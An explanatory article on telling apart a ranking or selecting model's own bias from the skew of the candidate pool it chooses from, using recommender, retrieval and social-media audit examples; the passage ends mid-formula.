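# Separating a model's own bias from the bias of the pool it chooses from

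## What is a candidate pool, and why does it matter where a skew comes from?

A candidate pool is the set of options available to an automated system when it makes a decision. Search engines, video recommenders, language models that answer from documents and agents that pick software tools commonly work from such pools. A first step gathers a limited number of options, and a learned model then ranks them or picks among them. If the results lean towards one group of items, such as one party's posts or one company's products, the lean may come from the model, the pool or both. Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017) drew this distinction for political searches on Twitter in *Quantifying Search Bias*. The tweets that match a query can lean one way before they are ranked, and the ranking system can then strengthen, weaken or reverse that lean.

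The learned model that ranks or picks is the *selector*. Machine learning often calls it a policy.

### One request, stage by stage

When a person opens the Video tab on Facebook, the system first gathers all the videos that might interest them, according to Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*, a public description last updated in March 2025. A lightweight model keeps about 1,000 of these. Other models predict how likely the person is to share a video, hide it or watch more than 30 seconds of it. The system then scores the top 200 videos for relevance and puts them in order. Which videos the person watches or skips affects later predictions.

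The *inventory* is everything that could have entered the pool, such as a whole corpus, catalogue or tool marketplace. *Candidate generation* cuts the inventory down to a candidate pool. The selector then turns the pool into an output, and the user acts last. Candidate generation exists because it takes less computation than running the selector on the whole inventory. In *Random Isn't Always Fair*, Bower, Lum and colleagues (2022), writing from inside Twitter, call it infeasible to rank every possible item for every user. They also describe how pools can become skewed independently of the selector. When candidate generation finds too few items for someone, popular items may fill the gap, so the same few items appear in many pools, even for people to whom they are not very relevant.

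In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a language model is the selector. In OpenAI's hosted version, a developer uploads files, and the service splits them into overlapping chunks of 800 tokens (a token is a short piece of text). For each query, a search step called the *retriever* returns at most 10 results by default and never more than 50, according to OpenAI's guide *Retrieval*. The language model then chooses among these results by drawing on some and leaving others unused as it writes its answer. The answer cites files, but according to OpenAI's *File search*, the response omits the search results unless the developer asks for them, so someone who has only the answer can check what the model cited but not what it passed over.

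An agent that calls software tools runs through the same chain. With Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, a developer can attach up to 10,000 tools to a request without loading their definitions into the context of the language model, Claude. When Claude needs a tool, it writes a search query. Anthropic's servers match the query against the tools' names, descriptions and arguments and return up to five tools by default, and Claude calls one of these or one of the few that the developer kept loaded from the start. (Since Claude writes the query, the selector has a hand in its own pool, which causes trouble of its own.)

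### Selector, skew, exposure

Formally, a selector is a probability $\pi(i \mid x, C)$ of choosing item $i$, given a request $x$ and a pool $C$. The probabilities of the items in $C$ add up to one, and every item outside $C$ has probability zero. A ranker that always puts the highest-scoring item first is also a selector, one that chooses its top item with probability one.

Even the best ranker cannot recover an item that the candidate generator left out, so that item has zero chance of being recommended. *CASP* (Chapagain, 2026) includes this limit in a model of two-stage recommenders. It proves that a team can lose all the available value if it picks its generator by a score that ignores what the ranker could do with the candidates.

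A *skew* is a measured departure of a group's share, or of its average score, from a stated baseline. A skew is not necessarily unfair. In *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) measured skew in LinkedIn's recruiter search as the natural logarithm of the ratio of a group's share of the top results to its desired share. In their example, 32,000 of 80,000 qualified candidates are men, so their desired share is 0.4. If the top 100 results contain 20 men, the skew is ln(0.2/0.4), or about −0.69. (The paper prints −0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm.) With a logarithm, half the desired share and double the desired share give skews of equal size and opposite sign.

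Geyik and colleagues allow the desired share to come from a reference population, a law or a voluntary commitment. A selector's *baseline* is the selection rule we compare it with to decide whether it is biased. The simplest baseline is a uniform random pick from the pool, but choosing a different one can change whether the selector counts as biased.

A group's share of a list gives equal weight to the first result and the fiftieth, although users are more likely to look at the first. *Exposure* is the attention an item receives when the system shows it, usually weighted by its position. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) models this with a cutoff and a probability, which depends on an item's position, that a user examines the item. A group with half the places in a list can therefore have far less than half the exposure if its places are near the bottom.

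A *position effect* is a preference for an option because of its place in the list. Users can have it when they read results, and a selector can have it when it reads the pool. For example, a language model given ten passages in one prompt may favour the first. The design of X's ranking model prevents most of this. In the May 2026 version of X's For You feed code, the model scores each post without access to the other candidates, so the score does not depend on them. A later step lowers the scores of repeated authors, so the final order does depend on what else is in the pool.

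### The pool is not the training data

A complaint about biased data could refer to either the training data or the pool. The training data shaped the selector's parameters during training and affects its choice only through them. The pool is the set of candidates the selector is choosing from.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), the paper that gave RAG its name, called these two stores parametric and non-parametric memory. The parametric memory was a language model with 400 million parameters. The non-parametric memory was an index of 21 million short Wikipedia passages, of which only a handful reached the language model for any one question. When no retrieved passage contained the answer to a question from the Natural Questions benchmark, the system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time. Clues in the passages may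 have helped with some of those answers, but the language model evidently supplied a good deal from training. Without any documents, it could complete the title *The Sun Also Rises* from its first two words.

A RAG system's answer may depend little on the pool. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) classifies this as an error called "parametric overreliance", where the response depends on the model's internal knowledge instead of the documents. The corresponding quantity for skew is *closed-book bias*, the skew of a language model's answers when it has no documents.

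The two stores are also repaired differently. Lewis and colleagues could update their system's knowledge by swapping the index. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) points out that developers have to retrain or rebuild the memory to add or revise facts stored in parameters. The two stores become less separate over time, because recommenders train on logs of how people responded to earlier recommendations. Past pools therefore create exposure bias in the logged data, which *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) aims to correct.

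### A model with two numbers

A very small model is enough to show most of the difficulty. Suppose a share $p$ of the pool belongs to group 1 and the rest to group 2. The selector picks one item at random, but it gives each group-1 item $w$ times the weight of a group-2 item. The total weight of group 1 is then $wp$, that of group 2 is $1-p$, and the chance that the pick comes from group 1 is

$$\frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}.$$

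With $p = 0.8$ and $w = 1$, the selector is neutral (relative to a uniform random pick) and the chance is 0.80, the same as in the pool. With $w = 3$, it is 2.4/2.6, or 0.923. A single $w$ is a simplification, because real selectors assign a different weight to every item and every request. The general form is the Plackett–Luce distribution, which Bower and colleagues use to produce whole rankings by drawing one item in proportion to its weight, removing it, and drawing again from what remains.

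Now suppose that someone has only the output, and finds group 1 in 92.3% of it. That is 12 picks from group 1 for every pick from group 2. In the model these odds equal $w$ multiplied by the odds in the pool, $p/(1-p)$, and many pairs of numbers have the product 12:

| Group 1's share of the pool (p) | Weight on group 1 (w) | Group 1's share of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.923 | 1 | 0.923 |
| 0.80 | 3 | 0.923 |
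| 0.50 | 12 | 0.923 |

In the first row, a neutral selector chooses from a lopsided pool, and in the last, a heavily biased selector chooses from a balanced pool. A larger sample of outputs would make the estimate of 0.923 more precise, but we still couldn't tell which combination of $p$ and $w$ produced it.

### What a wrong attribution costs

Suppose the operator in the middle row wants an even split. If it blames the selector and retrains it until $w = 1$, group 1 still gets 80% of the picks, because the pool hasn't changed. If it blames the pool and widens it until $p = 0.5$, group 1 still gets 75%, because the selector still prefers group 1. If the corpus contains only group 1, retraining the selector doesn't change the split.

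The *selector effect* is the change in output when the selector changes and the pool stays fixed, here 12.3 percentage points. The *pool effect* is the change when the pool changes and the selector stays fixed, here 17.3 points. Changing both brings group 1 down to 50%, a fall of 42.3 points, which is 12.7 points more than the two effects added together. That difference is the *interaction*, which belongs to neither effect alone because each depends on the other.

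Error analyses of RAG give some idea of how much effort could go to the wrong place. *Graph Topology Meets Energy-Driven Pathfinding* (2026) sorts 200 failures of one system. In 149 of them the initial retriever had found no document with the needed evidence. In 42 the evidence was there and the language model still answered wrongly. A team that blamed the language model would have been working on about a fifth of the problem. One should take the exact split with some caution, since it comes from the developers of a component that sits between retriever and language model, and they assign only the remaining nine failures to their own part. The split also varies with the model. Joren (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, found that the larger models of that year answered well when the retrieved text was sufficient and often gave a wrong answer, where they should have abstained, when it was not.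 Smaller models often failed even with sufficient text. (These are wrong answers and not skews, but the problem of whom to blame is the same.)

Tool use shows how an effect of the pool can be mistaken for a property of the model. In internal tests at Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 scored 49% on tasks with large tool libraries, and 74% when tool search replaced the full list with a few relevant tools. Opus 4.5 went from 79.5% to 88.1%. The language model was the same in each comparison. Someone who saw only the 49% could easily have attributed it entirely to Opus 4. Tool search also adds the step of writing a query, so the comparison changes slightly more than the pool.

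Who is responsible for a skew also depends on where it comes from. In OpenAI's file search, the developer uploads the documents, while OpenAI manages the search and supplies the language model. In Claude's tool search, the developer writes the tool descriptions, while Anthropic runs the search and trains the model. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, the inventory for Facebook's main feed consists of posts from the user's friends, the Pages they follow and the groups they have joined, minus posts that Meta has flagged. Suggested posts come from a separate system. A one-sided feed may therefore result from Meta's ranking, Meta's exclusions or the user's own choice of friends.

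### The pool depends on where one cuts the system

Each selector in a recommender has its own candidate pool. *OneRec* (2025) describes the typical recommender as a cascade of retrieval, pre-ranking and ranking, and in any cascade the output of one stage is the pool of the next. On Facebook's Video tab, for example, the 1,000 videos that the lightweight model keeps are the pool for the next stage, and the 200 that get a final score are the pool for the final scorer.

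In the two-number model, the selector's weight depends on where we cut the system into pool and selector. Suppose half of a large inventory is from group 1, and a generator keeps group-1 items at four times the rate of group-2 items. The resulting pool is 80% group 1, and a selector with $w = 3$ then picks from group 1 with probability 0.923. Cutting the system after the generator gives this skewed pool and a weight of 3, while cutting before it, so that the generator and selector count as one machine, gives a balanced pool and a weight of 12. Both descriptions, which are the second and third rows of the table, fit the same system, so a claim about "the model's own bias" is incomplete without saying where the cut is.

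Newer recommenders make it harder to separate the pool from the selector. Generative recommenders produce item identifiers directly, much as a language model produces words, and *Quantized Inference for OneRec-V2* (2026) says they remove the strict boundaries between stages. In *Gryphon-v2* (2026), the candidate generator and the ranking module share the component that encodes the user's history, so changing that component alters both the pool and the selector.

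The same model can also either make the final selection or supply a pool for another selector. In *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) list systems at the shopping platform Taobao that pass 1,000 or 1,500 candidates to a later ranker, and other systems, such as OneRec, whose first few outputs can go straight to the user. They then measured how reinforcement learning affects such a model. The training rewards the candidate that matches the user's actual next choice and penalises the other sampled candidates, many of which were plausible. On a dataset of Amazon office products, the share of test cases with the right item in the first ten results rose by 0.4 points, but the share with it in the first 500 fell by 5.1 points. The model had become better as a final selector but worse as a source of pools, and an evaluation of the first ten results would have shown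 only the improvement.

Some search systems have no intermediate set and rank the whole corpus. Kulshrestha and colleagues consider it hard to separate the contributions of data and ranking in these systems. Researchers can still compare two of them, such as Google and Bing, on the same queries if they assume that both rank much the same web.

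## How much can be learned by comparing the pool with the output?

In 2015, Twitter's search, unlike Google's, had a separate set of matching tweets to rank, so anyone who recorded both that set and the results page could compare them. Kulshrestha and colleagues did this with a method that requires only a score for every item and some subtraction, without access to the ranking code.

### Input, output and ranking bias

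Give each item $i$ a score $s_i$ between −1 and +1. In the Twitter study, +1 stood for a strong Democratic leaning and −1 for a strong Republican one. If $n$ items match a query $q$, the *input bias* is their plain mean:

$$IB(q)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i.$$

The results page needs an average that gives more weight to the top of the list. Kulshrestha and colleagues take the score of the top result, then the mean of the top two, then of the top three, and so on down to rank $r$, and average all of these means. With $s_{(j)}$ as the score of the result at rank $j$, the *output bias* is

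$$OB(q,r)=\frac{1}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r}\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}s_{(j)}\right).$$

The top result enters all $r$ of the means and the last result enters only one. The *ranking bias* is what remains after subtraction:

$$RB(q,r)=OB(q,r)-IB(q).$$

Suppose five tweets match a query and the search engine shows all five in this order:

| Rank | Score | Mean score down to this rank | Weight in the output bias |
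|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.500 | 0.457 |
| 2 | +0.6 | 0.050 | 0.257 |
| 3 | +0.2 | 0.100 | 0.157 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.025 | 0.090 |
| 5 | +0.4 | 0.100 | 0.040 |

The input bias is +0.10, the mean of the five scores. The output bias is −0.045, the mean of the third column, so the ranking bias is −0.145. The ranker still shows all five tweets but puts the one strongly Republican tweet first. If the top two tweets changed places, the output bias would be +0.175 and the ranking bias +0.075.

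With 20 results, the top one carries 18% of the weight and the top three together carry 41%. A single odd tweet at the top of a page can therefore produce a sizeable ranking bias. Kulshrestha and colleagues averaged over many snapshots of each query.

Because the weights always add up to one, a ranker that shuffles the pool at random has an average ranking bias of zero. The ranking bias is therefore the selector effect of replacing a random order with the real one. For the same reason, adding a constant to every score changes the input and output bias but not the ranking bias. This means the ranking bias doesn't depend on where the midpoint between two parties lies, which is useful because that point is hard to locate exactly.

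### Political searches on Twitter

The study covered 14 to 21 December 2015, a week with one Republican and one Democratic presidential debate. The 25 queries were the names of 17 candidates and eight phrases or hashtags for the debates. As input, Kulshrestha and colleagues collected every tweet that contained one of the queries, more than 8.2 million tweets from 1.88 million users. As output, they saved the top 20 results for each query every ten minutes, without logging in, so that the results would not be personalized.

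| Query | Input bias | Ranking bias | Output bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Average of 3 Democratic candidates | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Donald Trump | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Chris Christie | 0.27 | −0.41 | −0.14 |
| Lindsey Graham | 0.07 | −0.52 | −0.45 |
| Average of 14 Republican candidates | 0.07 | −0.18 | −0.11 |

The results for Sanders leaned heavily Democratic, and more than three quarters of that lean was present before Twitter ranked the tweets. Ranking had a larger effect for the Republican candidates. On average, the people tweeting about them leaned slightly Democratic, while the results leaned slightly Republican.

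The 28,800 saved pages are less independent as measurements than they might seem, because popular tweets stayed up from one page to the next. The pages contain only 34,904 distinct tweets, so if every page was full, the average tweet appeared about 16 times.

The input bias depends partly on the query. A random sample of 1,000 tweets from that month had an average score of 0.30, since Twitter's users leaned Democratic, but the tweets that mentioned Rand Paul averaged −0.18 and those that mentioned Martin O'Malley averaged 0.57. For the Republican candidates, the average went from 0.30 in the corpus to 0.07 among the matching tweets and −0.11 in the results, so the query shifted it somewhat more than the ranker did. Small changes in wording also mattered. The query "republican debate" had an input bias of 0.27 and an output bias of 0.53, while "rep debate" had an input bias of 0.40 and an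 output bias of 0.31, so the ranker reversed their order.

### Whose preference does the ranking bias measure?

A ranker can produce a politically biased ranking without using any information about politics. Kulshrestha and colleagues ranked tweets by retweets alone and found a ranking bias of −0.40 for Christie, compared with −0.41 for Twitter's own system. For the 14 Republican candidates, the average ranking bias was −0.21 with retweets and −0.18 with Twitter's system. Across all 25 queries, the biases of the two rankings differed by 0.05 on average, and they had opposite signs only for #demdebate, where both were within 0.01 of zero.

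A likely explanation is that many Democrats tweeted about Christie, but the most widely shared tweets came from Republican-leaning accounts. A ranker that rewards popularity would move those tweets up the results for everyone who searches. The match doesn't prove that Twitter ranked by retweets, because any signal correlated with popularity would produce a similar pattern, and the two rankings differed for Clinton (0.18 for Twitter, 0.33 for retweets). Still, it shows that the subtraction tells us little about motive or mechanism. Twitter chose a ranking that shifted the results, but that ranking may not have included any rule that favoured Republicans.

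### Two ways the subtraction can go wrong

The matching tweets may not be the pool that Twitter ranked. Suppose they average 0.20, and the search engine discards half of them as spam or as too old, leaving tweets that average 0.05. If it then puts these in random order, the measured ranking bias is −0.15, although the ranker is neutral. Subtracting the input average from the output average counts everything that happens between the two measurements as ranking. The results could also include tweets from before the collection week, which would be missing from the input.

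Outsiders would find it no easier to identify the true pool on today's version of the site. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced X's main feed back through the code the company published in 2025. The feed system gathers about 1,700 posts and filters them both before and after ranking, removing posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe. They found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. The parts that control filtering and ranking were among the hardest to inspect. Someone with the whole release therefore still can't work out which of the 1,700 posts reached the ranker on a given day.

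The scores are the other weak point, because Kulshrestha and colleagues scored each tweet by its author's political leaning. They estimated that leaning by comparing the topics the author followed with the topics followed by 865 accounts that other users had labelled as Democrats and 1,348 labelled as Republicans. As a check, they had crowd workers judge 881 tweets without seeing who wrote them. The author's leaning agreed with the text of strongly partisan tweets about three quarters of the time or more, but had little or no relation to the text of weakly partisan ones. One tweet in the Clinton results quoted the Republican candidate Carly Fiorina calling Trump a Christmas present for Clinton. Because its author leaned Republican, it was scored the same as an attack on Clinton.

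Errors of this kind cancel in the subtraction if they are equally common in the pool and in the results, but they may not be. Among US senators, the scoring recognised 98% of Republicans but only 86% of Democrats. Among ordinary users who stated their politics, it recognised 83% of Republicans and 89% of Democrats. Top results probably come from prominent accounts more often than the full stream does. In a worst case (half the authors belong to each party, every top author is as easy or hard to classify as a senator, and every mistake turns a +1 into a −1 or the reverse), this alone would create a ranking bias of about −0.17, almost the whole Republican average. But the error would push every query in the same direction, and the searches for Democratic candidates moved towards the Democrats. The scoring may have inflated some of the numbers, but it can't explain why the ranker moved results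 for each party's candidates, on average, towards that party.

### Facebook: friends, ranking and clicks

Researchers inside a platform can observe the pool directly. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, used Facebook's records to study 10.1 million US users who stated a political ideology in their profiles, from July 2014 to January 2015. The records covered 3.8 billion cases in which a friend shared a political or other serious news story, 903 million in which the story then appeared on the user's screen, and 59 million clicks.

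Bakshy and colleagues scored each story by the average ideology of the people who shared it. For a liberal user, a *cross-cutting* story is one that conservatives mostly share, and the other way round. The first two stages are percentages of stories:

| Stage | Liberal users | Conservative users |
|---|---|---|
| Stories from random users | 45% cross-cutting | 40% cross-cutting |
| Stories from friends | 24% | 35% |
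| Stories on screen (calculated) | about 23% | about 34% |
| Stories clicked (calculated) | about 21% | about 30% |

For the last two stages, Bakshy and colleagues give ratios. A cross-cutting story was 8% less likely than a like-minded one to reach a liberal's screen, and 5% less likely to reach a conservative's. Once on screen, it was 6% less likely to get a click from a liberal and 17% less likely to get one from a conservative. These ratios are weights, like $w$ in the two-number model, of 0.92 and 0.95 for ranking and 0.94 and 0.83 for clicks. Applying them to the friends' stories gives the calculated rows, if one treats neutral stories like like-minded ones. (A summary that the journal printed with the article has 15% and 70% for ranking and clicks, which do not match the article.)

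The paper's best-known conclusion is that individual choice limited exposure to the other side more than the algorithm did. The figures support this for conservatives but not for liberals, for whom ranking reduced cross-cutting stories by 8% and clicking reduced them by 6%. The largest drop for liberals, from 45% to 24%, came from whose posts they could see in the first place.

The sample is a serious limitation, as the team acknowledged in a follow-up post, *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research*. Only 25% of active US adults on Facebook stated an ideology that the researchers could classify. Men were more likely than women to state one (31% against 22%), and people who did logged in more often. Within the sample, people with weaker ideologies had more cross-cutting stories at every stage. The figures for the other 75% are therefore probably different, and a simple guess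 is that their feeds were more mixed.

Critics also objected to how the paper divided the work among the stages. It counted the choice of friends as an individual decision, although Facebook suggests friends. Solomon Messing, one of the three researchers, later conceded in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that the paper had ignored the possible influence of these suggestions. The ranking stage isn't purely algorithmic either, because Facebook ordered stories partly by which websites a user had clicked on before. Which stories appeared on screen also depended on how far the user scrolled.

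People click less on stories further down the feed, so Bakshy and colleagues adjusted the click figures for position, which is sensible for measuring what users prefer. As a result, if the ranker moves cross-cutting stories from the top of the feed to a place where users still see them but click less, neither the exposure figures (5% and 8%) nor the click figures (6% and 17%) include the lost clicks.

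Even with perfect records, the order of the stages affects how large each one looks in percentage points. The liberals' ranking weight of 0.92 removes about 1.5 points from a pool that is 24% cross-cutting. Applied first, to the random users' stories, it would have removed about 2.1. (A weight and a difference in percentages are different measures, and only the difference changes with the pool here.)

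### Facebook again, with a different pool

González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, studied the 2020 US election using aggregated data on 208 million users. They compared all the political news that could have appeared in people's feeds (potential exposure), the news that did appear (actual exposure) and the news people engaged with. They reported that ideological segregation was high and increased from each stage to the next. They also found a substantial set of news sources with an exclusively conservative audience and no liberal counterpart.

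Segregation here means how little liberal and conservative audiences overlap. The measure builds on an index by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro. The index is the average conservative share of the audience at the outlets conservatives visit, minus the same average for the outlets liberals visit. It is 0 if both groups use the same outlets in the same proportions, and 1 if they share none.

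The result depends heavily on what counts as an outlet. Suppose a video site hosts two clips in equal numbers, one watched only by liberals and the other only by conservatives. The index is 0 if the site is treated as the outlet and 1 if each clip is. Ranking can therefore appear to segregate people when it doesn't. Suppose half of each group's potential exposure comes from this video site and the other half from sites that only their own side visits. The index by site is 0.5. If the ranker drops the video site, the index by site rises to 1, but the index by individual page was already 1.

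Messing (2023), in *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, argued that something like this had happened. In the 2023 data, segregation was higher after ranking when measured by website, but there was no meaningful difference overall when it was measured by individual web page. González-Bailón and Lazer replied in the same issue of *Science* that segregation by web page did increase for posts from users and from Facebook pages, while ranking greatly reduced it for posts from groups. They also reported that a different measure, of how far audiences split into two distant camps, increased after ranking both by website and by web page.

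On segregation, Messing has the better case, because González-Bailón and colleagues themselves warn that website averages understate it. *Curation Bubbles* (Green, McCabe and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence for that warning. It examined sharing by 1.6 million Twitter accounts linked to US voter records, and both sharing and exposure on Facebook. It found that a source that looks moderate on average may publish individual stories that appeal strongly to one party or the other. But González-Bailón and Lazer's reply also matters for anyone who wants a single number for the ranker, because a ranker can have an overall effect near zero while increasing segregation in one part of the pool and reducing it in another.

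*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) compares the 2015 and 2023 findings, but the two studies used different pools. The earlier study covered posts from friends, and the later one added pages and groups, which Lazer told Northeastern Global News were a substantial source of the segregation. Green and colleagues plausibly suggest that people may follow a political page because of its politics, whereas they have Facebook friends and relatives despite political differences. Even the wider pool is only a starting point chosen by the researchers, since Facebook also recommends pages and groups to join. Neither set of records can show what the same people would have seen under another ranking. Finding that out would require experiments that change the feed.

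### Women authors, from the library to the recommendation

Ekstrand and Kluver (2021), in *Exploring author gender in book rating and recommendation*, ran the comparison over a longer chain. They linked library catalogues to three collections of book ratings and then trained ordinary recommendation algorithms on the ratings. For each collection they drew 1,000 users and generated 50 recommendations per user. For Goodreads, a site where readers list and review books, the share of women among authors of known gender was:

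| Stage | Women's share |
|---|---|
| Books in the Library of Congress | 22.7% |
| Books that Goodreads users had listed | 37.7% |
| All listings, counting popular books more often | 48.2% |
| Average user's own list | 44.8% |
| Recommendations, by algorithm | 42.2% to 49.1% |

The last row is close to a true selector effect, because all four algorithms use the same data and users. Their averages differ by up to 6.9 points. The lowest comes from an algorithm that recommends what similar users read, and the highest from one that recommends books similar to those the user already has.

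The table is not enough to determine whether the first of these algorithms is biased against women. Its 42.2% is 19.5 points above the share in the library and 4.5 above the share among listed books, which is the pool it chose from, but it is 2.6 points below the share in the average user's own list and 6.0 below the share of all listings. Ekstrand and Kluver decline to say which figure would be right.

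They do improve on plain subtraction, though. For each algorithm $a$ they fitted a line through all the users:

$$\mathrm{logit}(\bar\theta_{ua})=b_a+s_a\,\mathrm{logit}(\theta_u)+\varepsilon_{ua}.$$

Here $\theta_u$ is the share of women in user $u$'s list, $\bar\theta_{ua}$ is their share in the algorithm's recommendations to $u$, and the logit of a share is the logarithm of its odds. The slope $s_a$ measures how strongly the algorithm follows the user's balance. The intercept $b_a$ gives the algorithm's lean for a user who reads men and women equally. With $s_a=1$ and $b_a=0$, the algorithm would reproduce each user's balance, apart from noise.

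When the algorithms learned only from which books people had read or listed, most slopes were above 0.5. When they learned from the star ratings, the slopes were smaller and the intercepts negative, so a user with an evenly balanced list got more men than women. A single average per algorithm would have mixed up these two properties. (The user's list is not the pool, however. It is part of the request, and the pool is the whole collection of books.)

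The missing data are a bigger worry than the statistics. Ekstrand and Kluver could identify the author's gender for only about 35% of the Goodreads books, mostly because the records named no author. The true share of women among the listed books could in principle be anywhere between 13% and 78%. It is probably far from either extreme, but a difference of a few points between stages could arise just because gender data are missing more often for some kinds of book than for others. The library records also allowed only "male", "female" and "unknown".

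### Comparing supply with exposure from outside

Since most researchers have no access to a platform's pools, they often compare exposure with some public measure of supply. The number of posts is the simplest. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses it to model a chronological feed. If account $l$ publishes $A_l$ posts in a period, then for a user who follows the set of accounts $F$, the chance that a post they view comes from $l$ is

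$$q_l=\frac{A_l}{\sum_{j\in F}A_j}.$$

If a feed showed posts in proportion to supply, someone who follows three accounts that publish 10, 5 and 5 posts would see the first one half the time. If that account takes up 70% of their actual feed, its exposure is 20 percentage points above its share of the supply. Ranking, filtering and posts from accounts the user does not follow all contribute to that gap.

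The same difficulty affects audits that use one of a platform's feeds as the baseline for another. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) measures how much more often a type of content appears in X's For You feed than in its chronological Following feed. This is a fair measure of what a user gets by opening one tab instead of the other, but it doesn't isolate the ranker's effect, because For You also draws on accounts the user doesn't follow, so both the pool and the selector change. The paper also notes that each test account browses both feeds, and what it does in one may influence the other.

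A language model may have no recorded pool to compare its output with. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) instead compared authors whose papers three language models recommended with the real population of authors. The gender split was almost the same, with men dominating both groups, and the differences by race and country were not statistically significant either. The models therefore look neutral relative to supply, but the sample may just have been too small to detect a modest difference. The population of authors is also only a stand-in for the papers a model could have named, which may be mostly well-known ones.

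*Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) avoids estimating the pool's average by comparing near-identical posts by different authors in the same snapshot of a feed on Bluesky, a social network where users can build their own feeds. It found such duplicates in 250 feeds and compared the exposure that their ranks would bring. The posts in each set have the same text, feed and time, and are about the same age, so an uneven supply of content can't explain a gap between them. The study also examines whether the gap is related to the author's earlier exposure in that feed. However, duplicates are an unusual kind of post, and a feed that ranks two copies of a headline unequally may behave differently with posts that only one person would write.

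## What would an unbiased choice from the pool look like?

Ekstrand and Kluver had several figures to compare their book recommendations with and no agreed way to pick one. Kulshrestha and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with a random order, which is also a choice. The problem is general, because a selector effect is always a difference between two selectors. If $S(\pi, C)$ is a group's share of the output when selector $\pi$ chooses from pool $C$, the effect of $\pi$ relative to a baseline selector $\pi_0$ is

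$$S(\pi, C) - S(\pi_0, C).$$

Common choices for $\pi_0$ are a uniform pick from the pool, exposure in proportion to relevance or merit, and equal exposure for everything in the inventory.

### One pool, three verdicts

In a hypothetical online shop, half the lamps come from a large chain and half from small workshops. For one search, candidate generation returns eight chain lamps and two workshop lamps. The selector shows one lamp, which comes from a workshop 30% of the time. We measure relevance by the share of shoppers who would want a given lamp, which is 35% for each chain lamp and 60% for each workshop lamp.

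A uniform pick would show a workshop lamp 20% of the time. Exposure in proportion to relevance would give workshop lamps $2 \times 0.60$ out of a total of $8 \times 0.35 + 2 \times 0.60$, which is 1.2 out of 4.0, or 30%. Equal exposure for every lamp in the shop would give workshop lamps 50% of the exposure, if this search is typical.

| Baseline | Workshops' share under the baseline | Selector's departure from it | Verdict on the selector |
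|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform pick from the pool | 20% | +10 points | Favours the workshops |
| In proportion to relevance | 30% | 0 | Neutral |
| Equal exposure across the inventory | 50% | −20 points | Favours the chain |

Unlike the other two, the last baseline requires the selector to make up for the stage before it. Candidate generation had already cut the workshops' share from 50% of the inventory to 20% of the pool, and the selector would have to give each workshop lamp four times the weight of a chain lamp to undo that. A selector can therefore fail this test without adding any bias of its own. The first two baselines give the same answer whenever all the options are equally relevant, as with several tools that do the same job.

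Equal exposure also requires choosing a unit. If the chain is one company and there are fifty workshops, equal exposure per lamp gives the workshops half, but equal exposure per company gives them 98%. *A Graph-based Approach for Mitigating Multi-sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same problem with an algorithm that mixes often-shown and rarely-shown items in a list of three recommendations but can still give all three places to one supplier. One measure in *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026) uses equal exposure per supplier as its baseline. The suppliers are brands and brewers, and the measure is zero only when all of them receive identical exposure.

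### Fair in every request, unequal across the system

A random order can leave exposure far from equal, as Bower and colleagues show with a small example. Ten users each get a pool of four producers, drawn from ten producers labeled A to J, and look only at the top result. The first user's pool, in order of relevance, is A, B, C, J. The second user's is B, C, D, J, and the rest continue in the same way, so each producer comes first in exactly one pool. J is in all ten pools and comes last in seven of them.

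If the system ranks by relevance, every producer gets one impression. If it shuffles each pool, every member has a one-in-four chance of being on top, so a producer's expected impressions are a quarter of the number of pools it is in:

| Producer | Pools it is in | Impressions when ranked | Expected impressions when shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 each | 1 each | 1 each |
| D to I | 3 each | 1 each | 0.75 each |
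| J | 10 | 1 | 2.5 |

Within one request, shuffling divides exposure evenly, while ranking gives it all to one producer. Across the system, however, ranking gives producers equal exposure and shuffling does not. An auditor whose baseline is a uniform pick would correctly find that the ranker cuts J's exposure by more than half. Given the same ranker and pools, an auditor whose baseline is equal exposure would also be correct in finding no bias.

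Shuffling carries any inequality in the pools, here called *candidate-set imbalance*, into the impressions. Ranking cancels it in this example only because J is usually the least relevant option. If J had come first in every pool, ranking would have given it all ten impressions, and shuffling would have reduced that to 2.5. The arrangement in the example does occur in practice, because popular items that fill gaps in small pools are in J's position.

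The difference between one request and the whole system matters less for groups than for single items. Bower and colleagues point out that if every list gives a group the same fixed share, the group also has that share across the system.

### More weight for items that seldom enter a pool

The correction that Bower and colleagues propose leaves the pools alone and changes the weights in the final draw. Item $v$ in the pool of user $u$ gets the weight

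$$a_{uv} = \alpha e^{\beta r_{uv}} + \frac{1}{W_v + \alpha},$$

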